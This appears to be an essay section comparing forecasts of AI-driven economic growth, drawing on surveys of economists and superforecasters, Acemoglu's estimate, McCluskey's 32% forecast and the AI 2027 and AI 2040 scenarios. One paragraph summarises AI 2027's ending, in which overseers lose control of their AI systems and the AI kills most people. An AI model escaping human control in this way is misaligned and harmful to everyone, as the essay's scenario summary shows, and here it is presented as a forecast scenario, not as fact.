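The heads of AI companies tend to give earlier dates. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a September 2024 blog post that superintelligence could be "a few thousand days" away (Morris, 2024). Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. Fortune (2026) reports that by July 2026 Altman was thinking about what comes after superintelligence. Amodei's January essay put powerful AI as little as one or two years away. Altman and Amodei have the same commercial interest in optimism.

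None of these sources gives the share of forecasters who expect superintelligence by 2030. The closest evidence comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, in which Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked survey respondents how likely AI was to surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030. Economists gave an average probability of 14%, superforecasters 12.6% and the general public 18.1%.

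Almost none of the specialists thought such rapid progress more likely than not. One superforecaster, McCluskey, put the chance at 49% in a similar survey. He writes in Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) that only one AI expert and a few members of the public were more confident. The survey had 159 economists, AI experts and superforecasters, so about 1% of them expected such rapid progress. The question required capable robots as well as superintelligence, so more of them might have expected superintelligence alone.

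### What economists expect

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questions took an average of eight hours to answer.

Respondents considered three possible states of AI in 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI is a useful assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
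- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robot taxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if the AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. Economists assigned a 39% probability to slow progress, 47% to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress.

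The median economist's overall forecast was for the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year in both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. That is close to recent growth, although most official and private forecasts for 2025–2029 are lower, at around 2%.

If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects growth of 3.5% a year in 2045–2049, with a range of 1% to 7%. AI experts expect 5.3%. Growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the American economy about 25% larger in 2050, but it is still below the 4.1% average of 1951 to 1973.

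The rapid scenario is very close to full automation, which in Binder's model could make physical output double every year or two, yet economists expect far less growth from it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, lists the reasons respondents gave. Many pointed to the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity. Others mentioned ageing populations, wars, and the time needed to build power stations and robot factories. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none has done so before.

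Their employment forecasts suggest they also expect weak links. If progress is rapid, they think manual and industrial jobs will fall from 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, while care and service jobs will rise from 46% to 57%. More people would therefore do the work that is hardest to automate, as Baumol's cost disease predicts.

### McCluskey's 32%

McCluskey, who blogs as Bayesian Investor, expected the American economy to grow by 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. He put a 10% chance on growth below 11% and a 10% chance on growth above 85%. At a steady 32%, the economy would reach 16 times its starting size after ten years, but he expected growth to speed up over time, so his forecast implies a smaller increase by 2040.

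(These figures come from the institute's similar survey in February 2026, because he didn't keep his answers to the economic survey.)

He thinks AI and robots will replace most human labour in the 2030s whether progress before 2030 is moderate or rapid, so a two-year difference in AI progress would hardly change what he expects for 2050. He also argues that the usual evidence on slow adoption will stop being relevant once AI can create and run new companies.

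He suspects that the AI experts who took part were unusually cautious. The organisers listed 2,209 people in the AI industry, but only 30 completed the survey. Employees who expected their work to transform the world within a few years may have been less willing to spend eight hours on it. This is plausible, but it can't explain the economists' answers.

### How Acemoglu gets 1%

The economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives one of the lowest well-known estimates. He multiplies two numbers:

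gain in productivity = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimates that about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, are exposed to AI, and that companies could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He estimates that this would cut labour costs for the automated tasks by 27%, which lowers their total cost by about 14.4% because labour is only part of it. Productivity would then rise by 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.7%, over ten years. Companies would also invest a little more, raising the total increase in GDP to about 1%.

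The calculation is reasonable for the AI of the early 2020s, but it holds fixed nearly everything that superintelligence might change. It assumes that AI won't learn to do more tasks, become much cheaper or speed up research, and that robots won't take over physical work.

Even much larger numbers in the formula wouldn't produce an industrial explosion. If AI affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, the gain would be 25%, or 2.3% a year for ten years. The formula measures a single improvement in efficiency and leaves out the source of explosive growth, which is machines building more machines.

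Other estimates for current kinds of AI are also small. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Cunningham's (2025) catalogue of AI growth forecasts includes a more optimistic one of 15% over about ten years, which also leaves out robots.

### Factories in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, describes a far faster change. In October 2027, the people overseeing the leading AI company must choose whether to keep racing or slow down. In one ending they keep racing and lose control of their AI systems, and in the other they slow down enough to keep control. Superintelligence arrives after this choice in both endings, around the end of 2027 if they keep racing.

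In one published scenario, the United States and China create special economic zones in 2028 where robots can build without the usual permits. The leading AI company converts car plants to make robots, and production heads towards a million a month, counting vehicles and assembly-line machines. By 2029, in the ending where people keep control, robots are common and fusion power works. In the other ending, factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030. The AI then kills most people, and by 2035 its machines have launched trillions of tonnes of material into orbit around the Sun.

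This is much faster than the timetable based on Binder's model, in which American electricity output would not yet have doubled by early 2030. The scenario therefore depends on having production methods far better than those of 2017 almost immediately.

Kokotajlo and Lifland presented the AI 2027 scenario as highly uncertain. When they published it in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so AGI arrives earlier in the scenario than either of them expected.

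In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimates that AI has progressed 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. It considers the early-2026 section on automated programming accurate. But the scenario had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. The scenario's robot factories can't be tested yet because that part of the story hasn't begun.

The AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. According to a footnote quoted by one reader, world GDP still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, even though the agreement limits robot production. (The footnote's wording is "200x orders of magnitude", which must be a mistake.) That is about 70% growth a year, with output doubling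 every 16 months. So the group thinks AI below superintelligence would be enough for an industrial explosion.

### Altman's forecast for 2035

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) writes that robots able to do real-world tasks may arrive in 2027. He suggests that if people built the first million humanoids in the ordinary way, those robots might run the whole supply chain, from mining to chip factories, and build more robots.

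In "The Gentle Singularity" (2025), Sam Altman writes that by 2035 the world might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. He offers this as an example of how fast discoveries could come and gives no growth rate or calculation. He also expects some parts of life to stay the same in the 2030s, such as people loving their families and swimming in lakes.

His million robots would be a modest start, since manufacturers in the Epoch scenario make at least that many a year within three years of a surge in demand. The requirement that the robots can run the entire supply chain is harder to meet, and no current humanoid is close to doing so.

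### The forecasts side by side

The table also includes the faster of Jones and Tonetti's simulations and the timetable based on Binder's model.

| Forecast | Date | Premise | Quantity forecast | Value for 2040, or the nearest available | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | AI of the early 2020s, without robots | US GDP | About 1% higher after ten years | Share of tasks times cost saving |
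| Penn Wharton | 2025 | Generative AI spreads | US GDP | 1.5% higher in 2035 | Budget model |
| Economists, overall | 2025–26 | None | US GDP growth | 2.5% a year in 2045–2049 | Survey |
| Economists, rapid progress | 2025–26 | AI and robots surpass people at most tasks by 2030 | US GDP growth | 3.5% a year in 2045–2049 | Survey |
| AI experts, rapid progress | 2025–26 | Same as above | US GDP growth | 5.3% a year in 2045–2049 | Survey |
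| Jones and Tonetti, faster simulation | 2026 | From 2020, machines in every industry improve as fast as in computer manufacturing | US economic growth | 13% a year in 2040 | Growth model |
| McCluskey | 2026 | None | US GDP growth | 32% a year from 2030 to 2050 | Personal judgement |
| Timetable based on Binder | 2026 | Full automation is possible in 2030 | US electricity output | About 16 times today's | Input-output model |
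| *AI 2040* | 2026 | A treaty delays superintelligence to 2040 | World GDP | About 200 times larger after the 2030s | Scenario with an economic model |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Superintelligence around the end of 2027 | Physical industry | Trillions of tonnes in orbit around the Sun by 2035 | Scenario |
| Altman | 2025 | Superintelligence | Discoveries | Perhaps the start of space colonisation around 2035 | Personal judgement |

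### What separates 3% from 30%

Some forecasters predict low growth because they doubt that very capable AI will arrive soon. A median forecast can completely hide the small chance they give to much faster growth. Suppose an economist sees a 14% chance that output grows 14-fold in the 2030s and otherwise expects growth of 2.5% a year. Her median forecast is an economy about 1.3 times as large in 2040, but her mean forecast is about 3 times as large.

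Few economists in the survey seem to see a chance of explosive growth as high as 14%. Someone who did would give a very high growth rate for the start of the top tenth of outcomes. According to McCluskey, the economists' median figure there was only 5% a year.

Forecasts also differ in how much physical work they assume AI can do. Acemoglu and Penn Wharton mostly consider what AI can do at a desk, while Binder assumes machines can do every job in a factory or mine. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that this difference explains most of the disagreement. It says most arguments against explosive growth are really arguments that autonomous robot workers won't be possible.

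The survey is strong evidence against that explanation. Economists who were told to assume robots that could work in any factory still expected growth of only 3.5%. Some assumed slower progress in robotics than the scenario described, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it.

Cunningham similarly argued that forecasters disagree about future AI but mostly agree about its economic effects. Karger and colleagues tested this by measuring how much of the variation in the economists' forecasts came from each kind of disagreement. Two economists might disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, or about whether it would bring 3% or 10% growth. For growth in 2025–2029, disagreement about the economic effects accounted for 16% of the total variation, and disagreement about AI progress for only 0.3%. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

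This result applies to the people surveyed, almost none of whom expected explosive growth. It can't show why they disagree with Binder or the AI Futures Project. It also covers only beliefs about AI up to 2030, and two economists who agree about 2030 could still expect very different AI in 2040.

Weak links and slow adoption account for much of the remaining gap. In the earlier examples, keeping people in one task out of 20 capped growth at 20-fold, and a five-year delay cut the increase in American electricity output by 2040 from 16-fold to 2.5-fold. But the economists' answers imply a delay longer than five years, because 2045 is 15 years after the rapid scenario's robots become available.

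Alternatively, a boom could begin and end before 2045, so 3.5% growth in the late 2040s doesn't strictly rule out explosive growth in the 2030s. The survey asked about growth in 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, and Karger and colleagues drew a straight line between the two. An economist quoted by McCluskey pointed out that if adoption peaked in 2040–2045, growth afterwards could be much lower.

The economists' other answers suggest they weren't expecting one. In the rapid scenario, they forecast a median household income of $100,000 in 2050, after inflation, compared with about $81,000 in 2023. Output could grow much more than median household income if the owners of machines kept nearly all the gains, but the economists expected workers' share of output to fall only from 55% to 45%.

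Some of the difference comes from what the forecasts measure. In the table, the timetable based on Binder has physical output growing about 16-fold by 2040. McCluskey's forecast is much stronger, because his growth rate would multiply GDP, which includes services, by 16 in ten years. Suppose households spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on services, goods production rises 16-fold, and services don't grow. If each half keeps its share of spending, GDP grows only 4-fold, or about 15% a year, by the compromise measure used earlier for chairs and haircuts.

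The choice of measure can explain the difference between 30% and 15%, but 15% is still far above 3.5%. The rest of the gap depends on whether machines can do the work and how soon people let them do it.

### How far to trust the forecasts

Some forecasters have changed their AGI dates by decades. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, and it later moved to 2030. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 in January 2026. Revising a forecast in response to new evidence is sensible, but shifts this large mean that a date given today could easily be wrong by ten years. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has been more consistent. According to Fortune, he predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human level around 2029.

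Predictions about AI tests are easier to check because the results arrive within a year or two. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on tests in 2025. The test results are therefore some evidence of whose dates to believe, but not everyone bases their dates on test scores. Ege Erdil, a co-author of the review of explosive growth, has argued that human-level AI is decades away because he thinks tests are a poor measure of progress towards it. So he can expect explosive growth eventually but a fairly ordinary 2040.

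No one has a track record of forecasting an industrial explosion. Superforecasters earned their title mainly on geopolitical questions that resolved fairly soon. Economists know a lot about past growth, but no past economy had machines that could do every job.

The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for when machines would outperform people at every task, but 2116 for when machines could fully automate every occupation. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is a collection of tasks.

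Karger and colleagues acknowledge similar problems in their own survey. Each scenario combined software and robots, so people who chose the same scenario could have pictured different worlds. The website also displayed historical growth rates prominently, which may have pulled answers towards those rates. This could matter a lot when the question is whether past growth is still a good guide.

The models of explosive growth have a different weakness, which Vasco Grilo pointed out in Binder's work. They show that such growth is possible but not how likely it is. To get a probability for 2040, a forecaster has to multiply the probabilities of several uncertain steps. Suppose there is a 14% chance of capable enough AI by 2030, an even chance that robots can then do every necessary job by 2033, and an even chance that governments and companies let them expand without a long delay. The chance of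 all three is 3.5%. A forecaster who gives each step an 80% chance gets 51%.

The example shows how two people can accept the same growth model and give very different odds for 2040. Neither set of numbers is a measurement, and the steps aren't independent, since superintelligence would make capable robots more likely.
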